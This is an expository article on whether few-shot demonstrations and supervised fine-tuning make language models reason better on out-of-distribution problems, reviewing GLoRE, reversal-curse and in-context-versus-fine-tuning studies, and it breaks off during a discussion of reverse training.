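# Whether in-context learning and supervised fine-tuning improve language models' reasoning beyond the test distribution

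## What the question asks: demonstrations, fine-tuning and kinds of new problem

A language model is a computer program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities also depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which they run a very large body of text through the model and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The resulting model is called a base model.

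The two standard ways to improve a model at one kind of problem, such as logic puzzles, are to put a few solved examples in the prompt and to train its weights further on a larger set of solved examples. Both tend to raise scores on reasoning tests, but it is much less clear whether the gains extend to problems that differ from the examples. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "differ" and "gain".

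### Demonstrations, fine-tuning and written steps

A zero-shot prompt contains a problem and perhaps an instruction. The problem might be a very easy deduction, such as "All dogs are mammals. Alex is a dog. Is Alex a mammal?" (The premises come from *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, by Saparov, Pang and colleagues.) A one-shot prompt adds a demonstration before the problem. A demonstration is a solved example, such as "All cats are carnivores. Fae is a cat. Is Fae a carnivore? Yes." A k-shot prompt contains k demonstrations. These terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3.

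Processing such a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the demonstrations have no effect on a later prompt that leaves them out. This is usually called in-context learning (ICL), though the word "learning" may overstate what happens. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that OpenAI's researchers wanted their terms to leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training.

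Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does change the weights. The trainer collects prompts with target solutions and adjusts the weights to make each target more probable. For a prompt x and a target made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and the term inside the logarithm is the probability the model gives the correct next token, given the prompt and the target's earlier tokens. Suppose the target is "Alex is a mammal", each word is one token, and the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.25. Their product is 0.09, so the loss is −ln 0.09, about 2.4. If training raises the last probability to 0.75, the loss falls to about 1.3. The trainer averages the loss over all examples and adjusts the weights in small steps to lower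 it. Pretraining uses the same loss on far more text. In fine-tuning, trainers commonly count only the solution's tokens, not the prompt's, as in *Aegis* (2025).

The loss doesn't measure meaning. If the target is "Alex is a mammal", a model gets no credit for "So Alex is one too", even though it answers the puzzle equally well. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe this as a one-hot target, with probability 1 on the token in the dataset and 0 on every other. They point out that the token in the dataset is rarely the only valid continuation. A model can therefore lower its loss by getting better at the inference or at the phrasing of the training set, and a researcher can't tell which happened from the loss alone.

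With either method, the examples may include a chain of thought (CoT), the written intermediate steps before the final answer, as in "Alex is a dog. All dogs are mammals. Alex is a mammal. Answer: yes." A cue such as "Let's think step by step" can also prompt a model to write these steps without any demonstrations. Written steps let researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer, which can be right by luck. Saparov and colleagues, for example, translate each sentence of a proof into formal logic and check that it follows from earlier ones.

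### One problem, changed in five ways

Suppose every demonstration or fine-tuning example has the form of the Alex problem, with two short premises about familiar animals, one inference and a yes-or-no answer. New problems are in-distribution if they come from the same process as these examples and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. There are at least five ways to make an OOD problem.

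| What changes | The new problem | What a correct answer takes |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or answer format | Every dog is a mammal, and Alex is a dog. Which follows? (A) Alex is a mammal. (B) Alex is not a mammal. | The same inference, with a letter as the answer |
| Content | All wumpuses are gorpuses. Max is a wumpus. Is Max a gorpus? | The same inference, with words that mean nothing outside the problem |
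| Inference rule | All dogs are mammals. Alex is not a mammal. Is Alex a dog? | Suppose that Alex is a dog, derive a contradiction, reject the supposition |
| Length | All dogs are mammals. All mammals are vertebrates. Alex is a dog. Is Alex a vertebrate? | The same inference twice in a row, a proof depth of 2 |
| Domain | Every lease of more than three years needs a written contract. The Hill Street lease runs for five. Does it need one? | The same inference in legal material, plus a comparison of two numbers |

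A model could answer the original problem from the general knowledge that dogs are mammals, without using the first premise. Saparov and colleagues use invented words such as "wumpus" to prevent this, because nobody has general knowledge about wumpuses.

Test problems can depart from the rules used in training to different degrees. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters: moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet and rotating the order of the letters. They then tested the models on combinations that occur in training, new combinations of familiar operations, and operations that never occur in training. New combinations require less generalization than new operations, and the term "new rules" in a study may refer to either.

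Domain is the hardest of the five to isolate because it rarely changes alone. The lease problem introduces arithmetic and a different vocabulary as well as law. When *EffiReason-Bench* (2025) takes its demonstrations from one domain and its test questions from another, a drop in accuracy could come from any difference between the two.

It is safer to list how the test differs from the training data each time than to rely on one number for the distance between them. Zhao and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of problems. They show that if the loss on a problem can't exceed B, the expected test loss is at most the training loss plus 2B times the distance, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. This bound is informative for small shifts. But if all the training problems concern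 dogs and all the test problems concern wumpuses, the two sets share no problems, so the distance takes its maximum value of 1 and the bound permits any possible loss. Replacing "all" with "every" throughout the test set would also give a distance of 1, so the distance can't rank a change of wording against a change of rule.

Here, problems are "new", or out-of-distribution, relative to the demonstrations or the fine-tuning examples. The pretraining text almost certainly contains arguments by contradiction and remarks about vertebrates, so a model that solves a "new" kind of problem may be using an ability it already had.

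### Measuring a gain

Transfer is the gain in out-of-distribution accuracy caused by fine-tuning. Suppose, as an invented example, that fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80% on in-distribution problems and from 50% to 62% on wumpus problems, which are out of distribution. The transfer is 12 points, or 40% of the 30-point in-distribution gain. A model that scores 90% on wumpus problems both before and after fine-tuning shows no transfer, despite its high score.

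The ratio of out-of-distribution gain to in-distribution gain can mislead when the in-distribution gain is small, so it is more useful to give both gains than the ratio alone. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, divide a model's average relative gain on other benchmarks by its average relative gain in mathematics and multiply by 100. Two of their models, fine-tuned on mathematics in slightly different ways, get 68.6 and 741.5 on this index for other kinds of reasoning, but their average scores on those benchmarks are nearly the same, 45.3 and 45.2. The model with the higher index had improved very little at mathematics, from an average of 27.7 to 32.3. Nearly all of its gain elsewhere came from a single planning benchmark, where it rose from 10.7 to 69.3, and it got worse on two of the other three.

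A raw score also needs to be compared with chance level, the score that random guessing would get, which is 50% on yes-or-no questions and 25% on questions with four options. With accuracy a and chance level c, the score above chance is (a − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, call this "centered accuracy". On four-option questions, a raw score of 40% becomes 0.2.

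Besides guessing, a model can give the same answer every time, which scores 70% if that answer is right for 70% of the questions. Researchers who try many sets of demonstrations and keep the best one may also get a high score by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compared such results with the expected best score of several random guessers. Over 20% of the few-shot results that beat ordinary chance level failed to beat this stricter baseline.

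Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* treats 40% on a two-option test, which is below chance, as an unlucky random score. That is fair for a short test, since a guesser does that badly on 50 questions about one time in ten. On 1,000 questions it practically never happens, so something other than bad luck must be lowering the score, often the answer format. A guesser always names an option, but a language model may ramble, answer in a full sentence or run out of space, and the scoring program marks the question wrong if it finds no letter in the output.

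A hypothetical model that cannot tell right options from wrong ones is given 1,000 four-option questions. With a zero-shot prompt, it gives a readable letter on 600 of them, and a quarter of those letters, 150, are correct, so it scores 15%. After five demonstrations show it that the answer should be a single letter, it gives a readable letter every time and scores 25%. The ten-point gain comes entirely from better formatting, because the share of readable answers that are correct is still a quarter. A rise from below chance to chance is therefore no evidence of reasoning.

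The same effect can inflate scores well above chance, where it is harder to spot. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) describes a base model that answered a question about a runner's speed with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After further training, the model wrote the same letter inside a mathematical answer box. A scoring program that checked only the box marked the first answer wrong and the second right. Across 500 questions from the same benchmark, the gain was 30.6 points with this program and 9.8 with one that accepted both formats. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each, accepting both formats removed 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice questions outside the training domain, though it removed almost none for a larger pair with a different training recipe. Lyu's models were trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces its own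 solutions and gets a reward when they succeed. Demonstrations and fine-tuning can inflate scores in the same way, because they can also lead a model to put its answer where the program checks.

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides the accuracy gain from demonstrations into three parts. The first counts correct answers where the model had previously named a label outside the permitted set, and the second counts those where it had named a permitted label in an unreadable form. The third is the number of readable answers that changed from wrong to right, minus the number that changed from right to wrong. Only the third part reflects better judgement. With five randomly chosen demonstrations, on nine classification datasets and four models of the time, most of the gain came from the first two parts. Judgement improved little, and on every dataset it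 got worse for at least one model. It improved markedly when the demonstrations closely resembled the test question.

### Ability and its cause

Whether language models can reason about new problems at all is a separate question from whether demonstrations or supervised fine-tuning give them that ability. On the first question, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a five-page paper in December 2026 in which its model Claude constructs a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample*, found that the formal version of the proof passes three computer checkers and that the statement it proves matches the problem.

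A success like that doesn't settle the second question, which is the one in dispute. Today's strongest models have been through pretraining, fine-tuning and a great deal of reinforcement learning, and a finished proof doesn't show which of these made it possible. To credit a method, a researcher has to compare the same model with and without it on the same out-of-distribution problems, and rule out a mere change of format as the cause of any gain. Even then, it can still be unclear whether the method taught the model an inference or only prompted it to use one it already had.

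In *GLoRE*, a benchmark of logical reasoning, Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) argue that demonstrations and fine-tuning mainly adapt a model to the test distribution and do little to improve its reasoning. A second view is that models generalise further from material in their prompts than from fine-tuning on the same material. The third and most optimistic view is that fine-tuning on well-made logic problems teaches a model reasoning steps that it can use on other kinds of problem.

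## The view that gains stay within the tested distribution: the GLoRE study

In GLoRE (General Logical Reasoning Evaluation), released in October 2023 and revised in 2025, Liu and colleagues give the clearest statement of the view that demonstrations and fine-tuning mainly fit a model to one test distribution. They accept that models learn a lot from both methods but doubt that models learn logic.

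GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, got 87.20% on a set of questions from American law-school admission tests and 46.01% on HELP, which tests whether one sentence entails another when a term is swapped for a broader or narrower one. (For example, "No student left" entails "No first-year student left", but "Some student left" doesn't entail "Some first-year student left".) Liu and colleagues argue that the underlying principles of reasoning are the same across datasets, and that people who have mastered a pattern of reasoning can apply it reliably to new material. They conclude that a model whose scores vary this much is probably relying on superficial features of each dataset. On this view, solved examples help by revealing those features, and should stop helping on a test that lacks them.

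Human scores also vary between datasets. GLoRE gives a human average of 86% on LogiQA, which comes from a Chinese exam, and 63% on ReClor, the law-school set. Different people probably took the two tests, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but uneven scores alone are weak evidence of superficial reasoning. Stronger evidence would have to come from how a model's performance changes with demonstrations or fine-tuning.

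### Twelve datasets in three formats

GLoRE combines 12 existing or newly collected datasets, with 72,848 problems in all.

| Format | Datasets and number of problems | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | LogiQA 2.0 in English (1,572) and in Chinese (1,594), LogiQA22 (1,354), ReClor (500), AR-LSAT (230) | Four options, or five in AR-LSAT |
| Natural language inference (does one text follow from another?) | HELP (35,891), TaxiNLI (10,071), ConTRoL (805), NaN-NLI (259) | Entailment, contradiction or neutral |
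| True-or-false questions | ProofWriter (10,158), RuleTaker (10,068), FraCaS (346) | Yes or no, plus neutral in FraCaS |

LogiQA matters most here because Liu and colleagues used it for fine-tuning. In *LogiQA2.0*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the questions from the Chinese civil service exam and hired professional translators for the English version. One question presents the argument that medieval Arab poets had no interest in Aristotle's theory of poetry, because an interested poet would have wanted to read Homer, and nobody translated Homer into Arabic until modern times. The task is to choose the option that best supports this argument. The right answer is that some medieval Arab translators had Homer's poems in Greek, which rules out the possibility that they had nothing to translate.

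ReClor contains much the same kind of question. AR-LSAT comes from the same admission test as ReClor, but its problems are puzzles about ordering people, grouping them or assigning them to places under a list of constraints. LogiQA22 contains civil service questions from 2022 that aren't in the original LogiQA.

GLoRE's overall score is the plain mean of the 12 accuracies, so AR-LSAT's 230 questions count as much as HELP's 35,891. Random guessing from the answer sets in the table would average about 32.2%.

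### Demonstrations from the same dataset as the question

In the few-shot runs, Liu and colleagues put one, two or five randomly chosen problems from a dataset in the prompt before a question from the same dataset. Every model improved on average.

| Model | No demonstrations | One | Two | Five | Gain with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 32.34 | 32.89 | 35.03 | 39.62 | 7.28 |
| Falcon | 32.28 | 33.14 | 33.76 | 35.72 | 3.44 |
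| ChatGPT | 52.10 | 55.85 | 57.43 | 60.32 | 8.22 |
| GPT-4 | 66.34 | 70.31 | 71.44 | 75.83 | 9.49 |

LLaMA and Falcon, two openly available models with 30 and 40 billion parameters, started almost exactly at chance level. On the multiple-choice sets they scored around 20%, which is below chance. Some of their gain therefore probably comes just from learning to answer in a readable form.

GPT-4 started 34 points above chance, so format is a less obvious explanation for its gain, but it can't be excluded. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports that GPT-4 didn't reliably produce the permitted labels on inference tasks, even with instructions. In GLoRE, GPT-4 gained about four of its 9.5 points from a single demonstration, which is enough to show the labels but hardly enough to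 teach much logic. Results for each dataset would help settle this, but the few-shot table has only averages.

In GLoRE's ChatGPT row, at least four of the accuracies listed as zero-shot match the earlier study to the second decimal, including 52.37 on LogiQA and 58.45 on ConTRoL. In the earlier study, the researchers gave ChatGPT an example in every prompt to control its output. If GLoRE reused those scores, as seems likely, its zero-shot average for ChatGPT includes some one-shot results, and the actual gain from demonstrations differs somewhat from the gain shown in the table.

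The 2025 revision keeps this few-shot table but words the conclusion more strongly, attributing GPT-4's improvement to "statistical adaptation rather than true reasoning". The experiment can't support that claim. The demonstrations and the test question always came from the same dataset, so a model could improve by picking up either a superficial pattern or a reusable inference. Telling these apart would have required demonstrations from a different dataset, for example ReClor problems in the prompt followed by a LogiQA question. The study never tried this, so its few-shot runs didn't measure transfer.

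The revision also cites evidence that a model's chain of thought can correlate with its answer without causing it. That may well be true, but it concerns the steps a model writes down and doesn't show what the model gained from five solved problems.

A small experiment in the earlier study makes the gain even more puzzling. Liu and colleagues put 20 of the 2022 civil service questions to GPT-4 in a single chat window, then asked each question again in a fresh window. GPT-4 got nine right in the shared window and five right in the separate ones. On 20 ConTRoL problems, the counts were 13 and seven. Nobody told the model which of its answers were correct, so the earlier questions may have helped without supplying any solutions. With samples this small, the differences could also be luck.

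Demonstrations from the same dataset as the test questions don't always help, either. *AGIEval* (2023), a benchmark built from human exams, includes the same type of law-school puzzle as AR-LSAT. GPT-4 scored 35.2% on these puzzles without demonstrations and 33.9% with them. If demonstrations worked simply by exposing a dataset's statistics, one might have expected at least some gain.

### Fine-tuning on one exam and testing on others

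The first version of GLoRE tested whether gains from fine-tuning transfer to other datasets. Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on five multiple-choice datasets before and after fine-tuning it on LogiQA 2.0.

| Test | Main change from the training questions | Before | After | Points above chance, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | None | 18.04 | 52.74 | 27.7 |
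| ReClor | A different exam | 15.83 | 55.20 | 30.2 |
| LogiQA22 | Later questions from the same exam | 20.25 | 35.16 | 10.2 |
| LogiQA 2.0 in Chinese | Language | 19.06 | 31.18 | 6.2 |
| AR-LSAT | Type of problem, exam and number of options | 13.91 | 21.43 | 1.4 |

The last column subtracts chance level (25% for the first four tests and 20% for AR-LSAT) because every score in the "before" column is below chance. On AR-LSAT, for instance, about six of the 7.5 points gained only bring the model up to chance. Even the last column may slightly overstate the benefit of fine-tuning, since the untuned model could have had some ability that its unreadable answers hid.

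On ReClor, the gain is at least as large as on LogiQA itself. The 2.5-point difference between the two final scores is about what chance would produce in tests of this size, so we can't conclude that the model did better on ReClor. But it clearly didn't do worse, even though the ReClor questions come from a different exam, written in another country for another purpose.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an older model with 125 million weights, on ReClor's own training questions. It scored 55.01% on ReClor, almost the same as LLaMA-7B after training on LogiQA. This makes it hard to maintain that the benefit of fine-tuning stayed within LogiQA. It doesn't show that LogiQA prepares a model for ReClor as well as ReClor's own questions do, because LLaMA-7B is more than 50 times larger than RoBERTa-base.

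The first version of GLoRE said that the tuned model "can generalize". The 2025 revision leaves out the experiment with that model but still concludes that fine-tuning mainly improves performance on specific test distributions.

The importance of this transfer depends on how different ReClor is. Questions in both datasets have a short passage and four options, and the task is to choose what would strengthen or weaken an argument or what follows from it. The model might have become better at analysing arguments, or it might have learned a cue that exam writers in both countries leave in their answer options. Only experiments on shortcuts can test the second possibility. In either case, something useful carried over from one exam to another, which the strict version of the GLoRE view rules out.

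The AR-LSAT results best support that view. The tuned model scored 1.4 points above chance, which is indistinguishable from guessing, since random guessing on 230 five-option questions has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Training on LogiQA apparently didn't help it with constraint puzzles. But training on the puzzles themselves didn't help much either, at least for a small model. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on AR-LSAT, scored 30.90% in GLoRE and 23.14% in the earlier study. If models of this generation could barely learn the puzzles from direct practice, their failure to learn them from LogiQA's civil service questions is weak evidence about transfer in general.

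The Chinese result is also weak evidence of poor logical reasoning. The questions come from the same exam as the English ones, but LLaMA was pretrained mostly on English text. If it couldn't follow the Chinese passages, its score doesn't measure what it had learned about arguments.

LogiQA22 wasn't the easiest of the four transfer tests, even though its questions come from the same exam as the training questions and share their format and language. The tuned model kept only 10 of its 28 points above chance. It's strange that fine-tuning carried over to an American law-school test but largely failed on later questions from the exam it was based on, unless the later questions are unusual in some way.

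### Why GPT-4 did worse on the 2022 questions

In GLoRE, GPT-4's score also fell, from 72.25% on LogiQA 2.0 to 58.49% on LogiQA22. Liu and colleagues treat this as central evidence that language models are sensitive to the data distribution. But they tested GPT-4 zero-shot, without giving it demonstrations or fine-tuning it on LogiQA. The drop may show that GPT-4 is brittle, but it can't show what in-context learning or supervised fine-tuning adds.

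The comparison with ChatGPT weakens the case against fine-tuning. ChatGPT, which the researchers did not fine-tune on LogiQA, scored 52.37% on that test, almost the same as the tuned LLaMA-7B. On the 2022 questions, Liu and colleagues report 38.44% for ChatGPT, against 35.16% for the tuned LLaMA-7B in GLoRE. Most of LLaMA's drop therefore also occurred in a model without this training. The remaining three points might come from overfitting to LogiQA, though the gap is small enough to be noise.

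LogiQA22 might differ because of leakage, meaning that the older questions and their answers were in the models' pretraining text. The 2025 revision of GLoRE takes GPT-4's lower score on LogiQA22 as a sign that the model had limited exposure to the newer questions, and so as a reason to worry less about leakage. That's reasonable for LogiQA22, but GPT-4's score would also fall on new questions if it had memorised some of the older answers, so the result is a reason to be more suspicious of the 72.25.

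Another possibility is that LogiQA22 contains a different mix of questions. LogiQA's annotators sort questions into five types of reasoning, and the first version of GLoRE shows that the mix of types in LogiQA22 differs. It also reports that GPT-4 got 95% on categorical questions, which depend on words like "all" and "some", and 27% on disjunctive ones, which depend on "either … or".

With a gap that wide, the mix alone can move the total a long way. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test had only these two types. With 67 categorical questions in every 100, GPT-4 would score

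$$0.67 \times 95 + 0.33 \times 27 \approx 72.6$$

and with 46 in every 100 it would score

$$0.46 \times 95 + 0.54 \times 27 \approx 58.3$$

These are close to GPT-4's actual scores on the two datasets, although in the example its accuracy on each question type is the same for both. The real tests have five question types, so the true effect of the mix could be much smaller. A fair comparison would calculate accuracy for each type on both datasets, then apply the same mix of types to both.

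The published breakdown doesn't look reliable enough for this. It has 1,845 type labels for 1,572 questions, because a question can have more than one label (the question about Homer has three). GPT-4 answered correctly on 59% of the labels, or roughly 1,090. But its accuracy of 72.25% means it answered 1,136 questions correctly, and each of those should add at least one correct label. Unless some questions had no label, the two figures can't come from the same run.

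The size of the fall is also uncertain. When Liu and colleagues first tested GPT-4 by hand in the chat window, it got 73 of 97 LogiQA questions right and 54 of 112 of the 2022 questions, a fall of 27 points, which is about twice the one in GLoRE. Other GPT-4 scores vary even more. On AR-LSAT, it got 19 of 104 questions right (about 18%) in the manual test and 73.12% in GLoRE, while *AGIEval* reports 35.2% for the same type of puzzle. *AGIEval* also reports only 49.3% for GPT-4 on English LogiQA. The prompts, samples and model versions probably differed, and some of these gaps are larger than the fall that Liu and colleagues set out to explain.

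The hand-run study called both AR-LSAT and the 2022 questions "out-of-distribution" mainly because they were new, not because they differed from particular demonstrations or training examples. Later accounts tend to omit this distinction. For example, *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarises the results as showing that ChatGPT and GPT-4 both struggle with out-of-distribution tasks.

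### What later models scored

At least one newer model does not show the drop on the 2022 questions. In the 2025 revision of GLoRE, Qwen's open model QwQ-32B scored 85.70% on LogiQA and 86.30% on LogiQA22. DeepSeek R1's score still fell, but only from 76.22% to 71.63%. Both models were trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

QwQ-32B's result suggests that a change of exam year need not hurt a language model's performance. It's weaker evidence that the model learned to reason more generally, because the 2022 questions had been public since April 2023 and could have entered its training data. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, acknowledge that developers have tested and even trained models on LogiQA and ReClor over the years.

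Their own benchmark, LogiEval, draws on a wider range of exams. On 1,354 argument-analysis questions, seven reasoning models from 2025 scored between 81.20% and 89.90%, against a human average of 85.2%. (LogiQA22 also has 1,354 questions, so the two sets may be the same.) *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports the maximum score of 180 on the LSAT, the law-school admission exam that supplied questions for ReClor and AR-LSAT. GPT-4 had scored 163.

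High scores on argument analysis didn't guarantee high scores on other tasks, and this part of the GLoRE view has held up best. In LogiEval, OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on argument analysis, 89.90%, but scored only 54.85% on syllogisms. xAI's Grok 3 scored 88.22% and 51.86%. Liu and colleagues suspect that models have become specialised in the multiple-choice format. The scores are consistent with this, but they didn't compare the models before and after any particular kind of training, so they haven't established the cause.

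They also built a harder subset, LogiEval-Hard, on which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 37.97%, when guessing would get about 30%. They chose its 1,617 problems because a smaller model had repeatedly got them wrong, which partly explains the low score and makes it weaker evidence of poor reasoning. Any problem with a mistake in its answer key would also be likely to be included.

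## The view that learning from the prompt generalises further than fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues see the same weakness in demonstrations and in fine-tuning. The second view is that a model can draw conclusions from information in its prompt that it can't draw after fine-tuning on the same information. Researchers at Google DeepMind produced the best evidence for this in 2025, in a controlled study of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models at the time. They either put a set of invented documents in the prompt or fine-tuned the model on them. Then they asked questions whose answers followed from the documents but weren't stated in any of them.

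Most of these documents state facts rather than work through problems, so the study tests deduction from supplied facts. GLoRE's few-shot and fine-tuning runs instead test whether a model can learn a task from solved examples, and a method that does well on one kind of test could do poorly on the other.

### The reversal curse

The study builds on a failure that Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and found that the model couldn't answer when asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*. More generally, learning "A is B" in training doesn't teach a model "B is A", although each follows from the other.

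The training set had 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders as a hint that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings per order, making 3,600 sentences in total. For facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 got 96.7% of new questions right when they kept that order and 0.1% when they reversed it. For facts with the name first, the scores were 50.0% and 0.0%. Naming one of the 30 people at random would have scored 3.3%.

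The models showed no sign of partial learning either. Across 12 fine-tuning runs, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. None of the differences was statistically significant, and in 11 of the 12 runs the right name was on average slightly less likely. Even after training on 40,000 sentences, the smallest GPT-3 still got 0% of the reversed questions right.

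When the fact was in the prompt, all four sizes of GPT-3 answered between 96.67% and 100% of reversed questions correctly. But this test was much easier, because the relevant fact came directly before the question, after three demonstrations of the same kind of reversal, whereas the fine-tuned model had to recall one of the 90 facts it had trained on.

### The same documents in the prompt and in the weights

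The DeepMind team made the comparison fairer by putting the whole training set in the prompt, so the model had to find the relevant sentences itself. They did this with four sets of facts, three of which use nonsense words, as the wumpus problems do.

| Facts in the documents | What the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities | The name, given the description | Very good from the prompt; fine-tuning failed |
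| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The reverse: glon are less dangerous than femp | Better from the prompt, but well below the celebrity result |
| 69 syllogism problems, each with two premises such as "all A are B" and "all B are C" | The conclusion: all A are C | Better from the prompt |
| A hierarchy of 110 categories, such as "gruds are a type of abmes" | Reversals, syllogisms and facts about barely mentioned categories | Better from the prompt on average, with exceptions |

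The hierarchy is the most realistic of the four, because it spreads connected facts over longer documents. It is a real taxonomy with nonsense names, in which gruds are dogs and abmes are mammals. A reversal question might ask what kinds of abmes there are. A syllogism question might require the model to combine "gruds are a type of abmes" with the fact that abmes are warm-blooded. For the hardest questions, the researchers removed everything about a category except its parent, so the model had to infer all the category's properties from its place in the hierarchy.

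Two of the hierarchy results count against a simple version of the view. Fine-tuning beat chance on reversals, contrary to what the celebrity experiment would suggest. On the categories with only a parent, putting the documents in the prompt worked only minimally better than fine-tuning. So the prompt's advantage is large for isolated facts but smaller, at least for some inferences, when the facts are connected to each other.

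The nonsense words also seem to hinder learning from the prompt. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy from the prompt fell significantly, even though the logic of the task was the same. They suspect that models use a long prompt less well when they have no prior associations with its words. If so, the study may understate the prompt's advantage over fine-tuning when the vocabulary is ordinary. But the drop also means that in-context learning is sensitive to a change of content, which a general method of reasoning should not be.

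Model size also matters. With Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, putting the hierarchy documents in the prompt gave worse results than fine-tuning on some kinds of question, including syllogisms. The greater flexibility of in-context learning therefore depends on the model being good at using its prompt.

### A small test with solved examples

In an appendix, the DeepMind researchers tried something closer to ordinary few-shot learning. They invented an operation on mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on differentiation, and gave the model solved examples of it. For a product of two functions u and v, the rule is

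$$u \times v \;\to\; v \times u + u' \times v'$$

where u′ and v′ come from a table of odd substitutions. For instance, 64ˣ becomes x⁶⁴, and the sine function becomes one called "meep". The test problems combined familiar functions in pairs that were absent from the examples.

With few examples, in-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning. Adding examples barely changed the in-context results but kept improving the fine-tuning results. Both methods did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, which is mildly encouraging for both.

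The researchers call these results preliminary, and the scoring is a reason for caution. They measured how much of the correct answer's text appeared, in order, in the model's answer. The first half of the correct answer is the original expression with its factors swapped, so a model could earn considerable credit without learning the substitutions.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, call earlier comparisons of the two methods "mixed and inconclusive" and attribute this to inconsistent set-ups. The case that learning from the prompt generalises further is strongest when the prompt supplies facts, and extending it to prompts with solved examples requires separate evidence.

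### Why a model can know a fact and fail to reverse it

A few months later, some of the same researchers offered an explanation in *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025). The title comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but went straight to the right places when they later became hungry or thirsty. The rats had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues think that training a network's weights mostly fails to produce this kind of learning.

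Proponents of this view give the example of a model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". With that sentence in the prompt, the model can answer both "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" Without it, the model can answer only the first question. Training required the model to produce "Aristotle" after "Plato taught", but never to produce "Plato" from a question about Aristotle, so the weights encode the fact in a form that suits the first task.

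To test this, Lampinen and colleagues trained small models from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training data contained 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversals of all but 200, and some sequences included both a fact and its reversal. The models learned to recall the forward facts and could reverse a fact in the prompt, but their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero. After 19,800 examples, the models had very likely learned how reversal works, but they failed to apply it to facts that were only in their weights.

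The researchers then gave the models a simple form of memory by supplying each question with at least one relevant training document among several irrelevant ones. With this memory, the models answered the missing reversals very well. The researchers chose the relevant documents themselves, so this doesn't show that a system could find them unaided. When they left out the training sequences that paired a fact with its reversal, accuracy with the same memory was only about 12%. The models had to learn from their training data how to use a prompt flexibly, which fits Flash-8B's poor results.

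*Latent learning* also suggests why fine-tuning beat chance on reversals in the hierarchy. In a connected body of facts, similar things tend to have similar properties. A model trained on the fact that eagles are birds, and on text that often mentions birds with wings, may pick "wings" for eagles by association rather than deduction. Lampinen and colleagues built one version of the hierarchy with strong associations and another in which the wrong options had the same associations. Models without retrieval did fairly well on reversals in the first version and worse in the second, so some of the apparent deduction after fine-tuning is probably association.

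Fine-tuned models can still combine facts in ways that a single association doesn't easily explain. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned a chat model only on the distances between "City 50337" and various known cities. The model could then identify the city and name a food that is common there. So the claim that fine-tuning only stores sentences as written is too strong. One difference from the celebrity test is that many training examples depend on the identity of the same city, so inferring it helps the model predict all of them, whereas inferring the reverse of an isolated fact doesn't improve its predictions in this way.

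### Is the failure due to fine-tuning or to next-word prediction?

If the reversal curse comes from next-token prediction, a different way of training might avoid it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave early evidence that it does. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal test where Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it also helped a great deal to keep next-token prediction but train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names and other chosen phrases left intact.

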